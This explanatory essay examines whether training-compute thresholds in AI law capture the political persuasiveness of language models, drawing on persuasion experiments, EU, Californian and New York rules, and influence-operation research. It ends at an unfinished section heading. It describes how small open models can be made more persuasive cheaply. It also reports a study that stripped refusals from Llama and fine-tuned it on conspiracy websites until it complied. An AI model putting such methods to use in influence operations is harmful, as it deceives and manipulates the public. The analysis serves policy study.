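# Weak Persuasion Scaling: What It Means for Compute Thresholds and Influence Operations

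## Training compute, persuasion experiments and influence operations

Persuasion scaling is the relation between the computation used to train a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and the model's ability to change people's minds. The relation looks weak on political questions. Small models that fit on a laptop are nearly as persuasive as models that took many times more computation to train, and adjustments after training that take little computation can close much of the remaining gap.

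This is awkward for regulators, because several AI laws and policies use training compute to pick out the models that need scrutiny. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A model well below that threshold may be nearly as good at political persuasion as one well above it. People who accept the experimental results still disagree about whether this is a gap in the rules.

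### Counting training compute

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine what it writes. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed.

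For most large language models two numbers are enough for an estimate. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives developers this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

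Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that features in several of the persuasion experiments, has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP

One A100 would need almost 4,000 weeks for that. Meta trained the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, from the same family, on the same number of tokens, and the same calculation gives about 3.8 × 10^25. The small model is about thirteen times below the EU's threshold, a little over one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), and the large one is nearly four times above it.

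A model's training compute depends on how much text it is trained on as well as its size, though people often use size and compute interchangeably. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer used eleven times as much text. The distinction matters when reading persuasion studies, since some rank models by parameters and others by compute.

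Developers can also start from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent, a small error when models differ by factors of ten or a hundred. OpenAI has published neither number for GPT-4o, so outside researchers who want to place it on a chart rely on estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development.

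One reason to regulate by training compute is that developers know it early. Heim and Koessler point out that a company can estimate it before a training run starts, but can't test what a model can do until the model exists. They add that cloud providers can check it without seeing the developer's code or data, and that compute tracks cost, so a threshold mostly spares small firms and universities. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that big training runs are easier to detect than an algorithm or a dataset because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, and that governments can restrict who buys the chips.

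A compute threshold is useful only if training compute is related to danger. The link depends on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute predict text better. Better prediction has tended to bring better performance across many tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if misused. Each of these steps is a correlation with exceptions, and persuasion may be one of them. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", and the Commission describes it as an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present.

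### Measuring persuasion

To measure how persuasive a model is, researchers have to show people its arguments and see whether their opinions change, because there is no answer key, as there is for a mathematics test. As in medical trials, they randomly assign participants either to see the AI's argument or to join a control group that does not. The groups therefore start out alike on average, and a later difference between them comes from the argument or from chance, which matters less as the groups grow.

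In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 3,000 people to study how AI models affect support for the statement "The government should build more nuclear power stations." A thousand people discuss it with a large model, a thousand discuss it with a small model, and a control group of a thousand talks to neither. Both models have the same instructions to argue in favour. Everyone then rates their agreement from 0 to 100. The average is 48 in the control group, 54 in the small model's group and 55 in the large model's group. Each model's persuasive effect is the difference from the control group, which is 6 percentage points for the small model and 7 for the large one.

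An effect of 7 points could mean that everyone shifted a little or that a few people shifted a lot. It does not mean that seven people in a hundred changed sides. In a study of this size, the one-point gap between the models would be almost no evidence that one is more persuasive than the other. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for a divisive issue, chance alone could easily move the gap by two points in either direction. Comparing models therefore requires very large samples.

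Much of the evidence comes from two large studies that tested different things. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write static messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues. They randomly assigned 25,982 US adults to three groups. Three quarters read one AI-written message, a twentieth read one written by a human, and a fifth read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the issue on a 0–100 scale.

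The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested live conversations instead of messages. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults, most of whom were assigned to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after. The first rating lets the researchers adjust for each person's starting view, which makes the comparison with the control group more precise.

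GPT-4o moved people's views 2.9 points (41 per cent) further in conversation than with a written message. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

Participants in both studies were paid volunteers from an online research platform, which limits how far the results apply to politics outside a survey. In the conversation study, they could stop after two turns and keep the fee, but they continued for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, so they were doing more than the minimum needed to get paid. Still, they had signed up for a study, unlike a voter scrolling past a stranger's post.

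### Post-training, open weights and self-hosting

Pre-training, the main training run, produces a model that can continue a text but is not much use in a conversation. Post-training is further training or adjustment that turns the model into an assistant, or into something else. It usually takes far less compute: Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1 per cent of pre-training compute, though developers have since begun to use much more for the post-training of reasoning models. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

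In the conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making a model more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained the model further on about 9,000 conversations that had already proved persuasive, so that it would learn to imitate them. The second used a reward model, a separate model that scores candidate replies by how much each is likely to change the listener's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

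A count of training compute can leave out the reward model entirely. The reward model chooses among the chatbot's drafts while the chatbot is in use and does not change its parameters, so this step adds nothing to the chatbot's training compute. The Commission also allows developers to leave out the compute used to train the reward model, although fine-tuning does count.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, refuse requests and close accounts. With an open-weight model, such as those in the Llama family, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and modify them. When users run a model on their own machines, which is called self-hosting, no provider can see or refuse what they do with it. The hardware they need depends on the model's size. At two bytes per parameter, Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16 gigabytes and runs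 on a good laptop, whereas Llama-3.1-405B takes up 810 gigabytes and needs a server with several specialised chips. A low-resource actor, meaning a person or group without the money, staff or computing power of a state agency or an AI company, could therefore run a small model that persuades well.

### The stages of an influence operation

Concern about AI persuasion is mostly about influence operations, which are organised, deceptive attempts to shape opinion or politics by people who hide their involvement. The deception lies more in hiding who is responsible than in the message. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines such operations regardless of whether the content is true, so a network of fake local residents posting accurate statistics would count.

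An operation has to get through roughly four stages.

- **Planning.** The organisers settle on a goal and study their audience. DISARM, a framework for cataloguing the tactics of such campaigns, includes here the analysis of people's locations, political affiliations and finances.
- **Making content.** Somebody, or some model, produces the posts, articles, images or chat replies.
- **Spreading it.** The operation needs accounts, websites or group chats, has to keep them from being shut down, and has to get the content in front of people outside its own network.
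- **Being believed.** Some of those people change their minds, or do something they would not otherwise have done.

Investigators often divide operations into more stages. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) describe a chain of ten links that begins with acquiring assets, which can be as simple as an email address, though they note that not every operation goes through all ten. They use "engagement" to mean only an attempt to reach people outside the operation. Spamouflage, a Chinese network, for example, used popular hashtags to attract attention, but its posts typically got no response from outsiders.

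Persuasion experiments test whether a chatbot can produce arguments and whether people believe them, but not whether those arguments would reach people, because the researchers deliver them to everyone in the treatment group. An effect of 7 points therefore applies only to people who saw the argument. If hardly anyone sees it, the effect on public opinion is close to zero, however persuasive the chatbot is.

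Some influence operations can work without changing minds, by distracting people from an unwelcome story or stirring up those who already agree. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used Facebook accounts that posed as American to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Goldstein and colleagues treat this as a rare case with a traceable effect, because the protests would not have happened without the agency. Investigators usually have only clicks and shares, which are poor evidence of what anyone came to believe.

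### Three views and four questions

There are three competing views of what weak persuasion scaling means. The first is that compute thresholds miss persuasion risk, because the model a manipulator would use can fall far below any legal threshold. The second is that the thresholds still suit their intended purpose of identifying the most capable general models for closer scrutiny, and that other rules should deal with persuasion. The third is that influence operations fail because they lack an audience, and better arguments would not get them one.

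People who hold these views part company on four questions, all of them at least partly open to evidence:

1. How much more persuasive does a model become with each tenfold increase in training compute?
2. Can a low-resource actor really bring a cheap model up to the level of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, and do it without help from a large AI company?
3. What have known influence operations gained from AI so far: better arguments, a bigger audience, or only cheaper text? When the UK's AI Security Institute summarised the conversation study in *How do AI models persuade?* (2025), its researchers reported little evidence that anyone was using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale, and warned that this could change.
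4. Is there anything better to track or regulate than training compute, and could a regulator measure it in time to act?

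## The case that compute thresholds miss persuasion risk

People who think compute thresholds miss persuasion risk can put their case in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's persuasiveness depends only weakly on its training compute.
2. Cheap adjustments after pre-training can raise it a good deal, and they add little or nothing to the compute that regulators count.
3. Anyone can download the small models on which these adjustments work, and run the result unsupervised.
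4. A compute threshold therefore exempts models that are able to do the harm, and goes on exempting them however persuasive they become.

The problem goes beyond where the EU sets its threshold. The rule puts extra duties on GPT-4o, whose use OpenAI can supervise, but none on a Llama-3.1-8B tuned at home, where nobody supervises it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use small tuned models to get around the safeguards on the largest proprietary models.

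Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) made an early version of the argument in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, aimed at the EU's AI Act and SB-1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024. Working at Adobe, they searched 180 million tweets from company accounts and found about 1.6 million pairs in which an account had posted nearly the same message twice within 45 days and one version had drawn far more likes. They trained a small model on these pairs to rewrite the less-liked version as the more-liked one. It outperformed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they estimated to be 13 to 100 times its size, although larger models generally did better without this training. Liking a company's tweet is very different from changing a political opinion, so the result is stronger evidence about the effects of training than about political persuasion.

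Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured opinions directly by comparing the positions of 835 US adults before and after they read texts on ten issues, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state. The researchers started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with most of its refusals stripped out. It still declined to write more persuasively, so they fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites until it complied. Further fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the shift in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest effect. Texts from GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which is odd, because comparable models move opinions by several points in other experiments. The study is therefore poor evidence that a small model beats a large one, though it is decent evidence that cheap fine-tuning makes a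 model more persuasive.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a similar pattern when language models try to persuade each other. Qwen3-8b, an open model with 8 billion parameters, did about as well as much larger proprietary models. But language models were easier to manipulate than people in the same setting, so this is weak evidence on its own.

This conclusion applies only to persuasion. If a model's ability to find software flaws or help design a pathogen rises steeply with training compute, a threshold can be a good filter for those dangers while missing persuasion risk. Heim and Koessler call compute thresholds one tool among many and never claimed they were sufficient.

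It also doesn't follow that small models cause large harm. "Able to do the harm" means only that a small model would change people's minds about as well as a large one if they talked to it. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), an early version of the static-message study, found that models far smaller than the largest could match human writers, and concluded that more people might now be able to run influence campaigns. One could also conclude that a manipulator could always have achieved the same persuasive effect by hiring a writer, and that what the model adds is cheap text in unlimited amounts.

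### Where the tested models fall

In the EU, a model counts as general-purpose at roughly 10^23 FLOP, which gives its developer basic documentation duties, and the threshold for systemic risk is 10^25. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26, which other American measures have also used. The table compares these three thresholds with the compute estimates that Hackenburg and colleagues used for six of the models in their conversation study.

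| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 | about 2.6 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | about 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok-3 | about 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most persuasive model in the study was the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, with an effect of 11.8 points. A 10^26 threshold would exempt it but cover GPT-4.5, at 10.5 points, and Grok-3, at 9.1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of only 8.6 points. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the two GPT-4o versions differ only in their post-training, so they share a row in the table, and any compute threshold would cover both or neither.

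On this evidence, the EU's 10^25 threshold does better. It covers both versions of GPT-4o and the two larger models, and the study's highest scores all came from models above it. But it exempts Llama-3.1-8B, which reached about 9 points once the researchers added a reward model. That score is roughly level with the older GPT-4o's and clearly below the newer one's.

Some of the compute figures are uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the researchers relied on industry insiders who said it took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, which would put it below 10^26 as well and leave only Grok-3 above. Epoch AI inferred GPT-4o's figure from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size in either direction would still leave GPT-4o between 10^25 and 10^26.

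### Lowering the line

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold until it covers the small models. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would still miss Llama-3.1-8B, so the next round number to try is 10^23.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, about ten times as many. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted developers instead of models. By their count, fewer than 40 organisations had passed 10^24 FLOP by December 2024, and fewer than 20 had passed 10^25. They thought a regulator could cope with a few dozen organisations but would struggle to monitor the hundreds of models above 10^23.

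These numbers are already out of date and growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone. Many small models also go unrecorded because nobody announces them or they are not notable enough to enter a database.

A threshold at 10^23 would also cover smaller developers. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a training run at 10^25 costs tens of millions of dollars. A run a hundred times smaller should cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a start-up or a well-funded university group can afford. The threshold would then lose one of its main attractions, which is that it exempts such developers. Regulators would also have to rely on compute figures reported by many more developers. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking these figures.

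Even then, the threshold would cover the original model rather than the version tuned for persuasion. Epoch AI counts training runs, so it treats a model and everything people later build on it as one entry. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama listed in December 2024 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. A persuasion-tuned Llama-3.1-8B would either be one more of these or sit unlisted on someone's laptop. If Meta had to test the original, it would find a persuasive effect of about 6 points. It would find the 9 points that the model reaches with a reward model only if the rules required Meta to try one. Meta could not recall the copies that people have already downloaded, whatever the test found.

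A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would still miss smaller models such as Qwen1.5-4B, which Hackenburg and colleagues included in their first experiment and which used 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP. If next year's 4-billion-parameter model is as persuasive as last year's 8-billion-parameter one, the threshold has to be lowered again.

Regulators are under pressure to raise compute thresholds because the number of models above them is expected to grow. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to handle very many models or keep raising the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would keep the list of covered models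 short but exempt a model like the March 2025 GPT-4o.

### Hooker's general critique

The computer scientist Sara Hooker had criticised compute thresholds on broader grounds before most of the persuasion results appeared. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main reason is that compute predicts performance only loosely, and the relationship keeps changing. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

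Those comparisons use parameter counts, so they overstate the problem for a rule that counts compute. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, and every extra token adds to the FLOP count. But Hooker credits much of the progress to better data and training methods, which don't add to it.

She also objects that thresholds don't account for what happens after training. A developer can have a model draft several answers and keep the best, let it look things up, or give it whole books to read, all with little or no extra training compute. This applies directly to persuasion, since the reward model in the conversation study worked by choosing the best of several drafts. Looking things up might also help a small model, since the most persuasive chatbots in that study generally made the most factual claims.

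A related objection is that a compute threshold applies to one model at a time, whereas people use systems made of several. The reward model that helped Llama-3.1-8B was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the system combined a model far below the EU's threshold with one well above it. Anyone who wants to copy the experiment cheaply has to find a substitute for GPT-4o.

Hooker's objection about prediction applies less well to persuasion. She argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. A threshold set too low would cover more models than regulators can handle, and one set too high would have little effect. If an ability appears suddenly, there is a right place to set the threshold, even if it is hard to find, but persuasiveness rises so gradually with compute that there may be no right place.

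The executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and one could imagine a similar threshold for persuasion. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid the biological threshold by keeping biological sequences under half of the training data. A persuasion threshold would be even harder to define, because a persuasive chatbot learns from the same text as every other chatbot, whereas a biological model is recognisable from its training data.

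She prefers a threshold that adjusts each year to catch a fixed percentage of new models, combined with an index of several risk measures. If the threshold still ranked models by compute, it would become worse at catching persuasion risk, because it would rise with the largest models and leave the small ones further below. The index could help, but only if one of its measures were a test of persuasion.

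### Loopholes and which ones matter for persuasion

Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds but improve them. They describe four techniques that let a developer build a more capable model while staying under the threshold: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding one, and using more compute for each answer. Their typical case is a company that would otherwise have crossed the threshold. But someone who wants a persuasive chatbot can start with Llama-3.1-8B and doesn't need to come close to the threshold, so most of the proposed changes wouldn't affect them.

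Fine-tuning shows the difference best. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, roughly the smallest increase that reliably improves a model's general performance. A lower bar, they argue, would bury regulators in harmless modifications. For Llama-3.1-8B, 15 per cent is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned on 9,270 persuasive conversations. If each came to 2,000 tokens, a single pass through them would take

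6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.9 × 10^7) ≈ 9 × 10^17 FLOP

That is about a millionth of the model's original training compute, and would take one A100 less than an hour at its rated speed. The 15 per cent rule would let through a fine-tuning run 100,000 times as large. EU law already counts fine-tuning towards the total, but an extra millionth makes no practical difference. The 15 per cent rule is reasonable for general ability, which fine-tuning rarely changes much. But persuasion is a narrower skill, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves note that fine-tuning has most effect on narrow tasks.

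Spending more compute on each answer is the other technique with a clear use in persuasion. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, in general, a developer who spends 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each answer can get the same performance with about 100 times less training compute. In the conversation study, the reward model added 2.3 points to the two Llama models. By the study's own scaling estimates, the same gain would take roughly 20 to 30 times more training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding the extra compute used on answers to the model's training total. A regulator could ask that of a company selling access to a chatbot, but couldn't know how many drafts someone running a model at home generates.

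Model reuse mostly means distillation, in which a small model learns from text that a larger one has written. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can reduce training compute by up to a factor of ten. Its value for persuasion is uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on conversations from a pool that included GPT-4o's, so it was partly learning from a larger model, but it did not become detectably more persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues did get a gain from fine-tuning, but with different data and with written texts instead of conversations. The suggested fix is to make the threshold ten times lower for any model built this way. In the EU that would mean 10^24, and Llama-3.1-8B would still fall just below it.

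Expansion (adding untrained parameters to a trained model, then training the larger model) saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. It helps developers build bigger general-purpose models, so it is of little use to a propagandist who is content with a small one.

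## The case for keeping compute thresholds

Someone can accept every result on persuasion so far and still want to keep compute thresholds. Defenders see a threshold as a way to choose which models to examine more closely, and they rely on later tests to find out what those models can do. Heim and Koessler give the fullest version of this case. They want regulators to use training compute only as an "initial filter", and they think Hooker's critique overlooks this purpose.

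### A filter followed by a test

Testing a model for dangerous abilities reveals more about risk than measuring its training compute does, but testing takes experts and time, while compute is easy to measure. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that crossing a compute threshold should trigger duties that are fairly cheap or that a regulator can lift later, such as notifying the authorities, running evaluations and guarding the model against theft. The evaluation results should then determine which expensive safeguards the developer needs.

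Regulators in other fields also use simple thresholds to decide what needs closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a thorough ecological assessment only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess the systemic risks they create, even though the user count isn't meant to measure how much harm a platform does.

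Heim and Koessler also do not want most AI law to depend on compute. They would apply copyright and privacy rules to every general-purpose model, rules against discrimination wherever an employer or a school uses AI, and criminal law to everyone. A propagandist who uses a small model therefore escapes only the duties that depend on compute, which fall on developers anyway.

The comparison with screening also shows the weak point of compute thresholds. The second stage of screening can clear false alarms but can't catch cases the first stage missed, so the first stage must miss few. Heim and Koessler believe that most of the models a threshold filters out are highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm. The experiments give reason to doubt this for political persuasion.

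Cloud providers could check developers' compute figures partly from data they already have. Ansari finds that providers record chip types, hours of use and power draw for billing, and reports that classifiers can recognise AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy, at least when nobody is trying to disguise it. These records don't cover machines that people own, so they would miss an hour of fine-tuning on a single chip at home. The same job would be hard to spot even in a data centre.

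### What each threshold triggers

The EU uses its 10^25 FLOP threshold as a proxy for capability. The AI Act's extra duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and regulators presume that a model above the threshold has them. The European Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so a model that qualifies today may not qualify in a few years. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

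A developer can contest the presumption by showing, with benchmark results or forecasts, that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. It bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The developer cannot avoid these duties by arguing that its safeguards have made a dangerous model safe, because the Commission considers those safeguards part of what the law requires.

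The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this power is meant for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. The criteria include the model's size, training data quality, capabilities and number of users. Defenders can therefore fairly point out that the EU threshold is not a hard floor.

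Using this power against a small persuasive model would be difficult, however. The model's capabilities or impact must match those of the most advanced models, and matching them at one skill may not be enough. The Act also defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If a model that runs on a laptop persuades people about as well as GPT-4o, persuasion is arguably not specific to advanced models, and on a literal reading it isn't a systemic risk. The EU's code of practice for developers nevertheless treats harmful manipulation as one.

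The lower EU figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. It is roughly the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP still doesn't count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model can count even if it was trained with less than 10^23. At this lower level, developers must provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but they don't have to look for dangerous abilities.

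The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the delay is 12 to 16 months and the amendment rolled back no rules already in force. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so the 10^25 presumption still applies. The Commission's power to fine developers who breach those duties began on 2 August 2026.

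California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it must publish basic information about each model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and assess their models for catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also limits the causes to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape human control. Political manipulation isn't on the list, so SB 53 doesn't require developers to test how well a model persuades, even if they trained it with 10^27 operations.

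New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. It has the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test, but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
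| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23, indicative | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | An outside modifier takes on duties above a third of the original compute |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25, open to rebuttal | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The developer's own later training counts towards the total; the one-third guideline applies to outsiders |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Public information and incident reports; safety framework for large companies | Fine-tuning counts towards the total |
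| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Modelled on California's rule |

Congress could override both state laws but had not done so by mid-September 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would suspend state AI laws for three years. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department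 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

### Persuasion training under the modification rules

A propagandist would normally start from a model someone else trained, so the rules on later modification matter more here than the thresholds. If Meta trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the model's total. An outsider who does the same becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

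The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed number because the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model. With the usual approximation, the model's size cancels out:

(6 × P × D_new) ÷ (6 × P × D_original) = D_new ÷ D_original

The result therefore depends on how much text the modifier uses compared with the original developer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a third of the original text is 5.2 trillion tokens. At 2,000 tokens per conversation, a propagandist would need 2.6 billion persuasive conversations to reach the one-third mark, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used 9,270.

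If the propagandist could not estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission would use a third of 10^23 FLOP as the threshold instead. That is still about 37,000 times the compute of the persuasion run. Even a modifier who crossed that threshold would only have to document the changes and the new data, because Llama-3.1-8B isn't in the systemic-risk class. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may qualify now and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

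California's rule counts fine-tuning on top of the original training run, but the total for a persuasion-tuned Llama-3.1-8B is still about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, more than 130 times below the threshold of 10^26. Someone could repeat the persuasion training a hundred million times without reaching the threshold. New York legislators originally wanted to cover models distilled from a frontier model as well, but only if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, and the persuasion run would cost a few dollars.

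Training an 8-billion-parameter model to persuade therefore triggers no requirements under any of these laws. Meta has to complete some EU paperwork for the original model, but it has until August 2027 because it released the model before August 2025.

Heim and Koessler would not change this. They would exclude post-training compute from the count because it is usually small, scaling laws describe pre-training, and so many people fine-tune models that measuring each version again would be unmanageable. They want the original developer to test its model with fine-tuning and other enhancements applied, to show what users could get it to do. But only developers of models above the threshold would have to run those tests, so Llama-3.1-8B would be exempt.

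### Better post-training at large developers

Defenders of compute thresholds can still argue that frontier models matter for persuasion, because large developers usually have the best post-training. For example, the 3.2-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is larger than the gain the Llama models got from the reward model. OpenAI has far more staff, user data and computing power than someone tuning Llama at home, so it is likely to find better post-training methods first.

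The EU threshold puts both versions under scrutiny, and a first filter doesn't need to distinguish between them. The Commission expects developers to keep assessing systemic risks for as long as the model is in use. If OpenAI's assessment covered persuasion, it could detect an update that made the model more persuasive.

But a lead in post-training may not last. Other developers can copy published techniques or distil a large model into a small one, and the Commission lets them leave the large model's training compute out of the small model's total. OpenAI also is not known to have intended to make GPT-4o better at political persuasion. Someone who trains a small model solely for that purpose might make it more persuasive than GPT-4o with much less compute.

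### Whether pre-training sets a ceiling

Post-training may also have limits that depend on the underlying model. Heim and Koessler expect it to improve models gradually without letting them catch up with models pre-trained on orders of magnitude more compute. They add that some techniques work better on larger models. If this holds for persuasion, post-training will eventually stop making a small model more persuasive while a frontier model continues to improve.

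The best evidence for such ceilings comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected results for about 7,000 model versions and asked how well a post-trained model can do, given the compute that went into pre-training. On each of six benchmarks they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of compute fail to beat, which excludes a few freak results. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

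q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here q is the ceiling and z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, y₀ sets the lowest score, L sets how far the curve can rise above it, and a shifts the curve left or right. β is the important number because it sets how quickly the ceiling rises with compute. If β is zero, extra compute does not change the ceiling.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to older models and checked it against newer ones. On four benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning, the ceiling for a given amount of compute barely moved. In mathematics it kept rising, so newer models scored higher with the same compute, and on a test of following instructions it shifted by a smaller amount. This supports the defenders' claim that pre-training compute limits what post-training can achieve, at least for several abilities over a few years.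 But the curve did only modestly better than a flat line that ignored compute. Across all six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve missed its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the flat line.

None of the six benchmarks measures persuasion, and the results could either support or weaken the case for compute thresholds. Post-training adds little on knowledge tests, where pre-trained models already score close to the ceiling, but a great deal in mathematics and following instructions. If the most persuasive chatbots make more factual claims because they know more, a small model's persuasiveness may level off early, but if post-training taught them to make more claims, a small model could learn to do the same.

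The curve's shape also weakens the defence. An S-curve flattens towards the top, so a ceiling can depend on compute and still be nearly the same for a medium-sized model and a huge one. To show that thresholds track persuasion, defenders would need evidence that the persuasion ceiling is still rising between about 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. *Prescriptive Scaling* can't provide that evidence, although its method could if someone tested enough post-trained models on real people.

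### Agents that run whole campaigns

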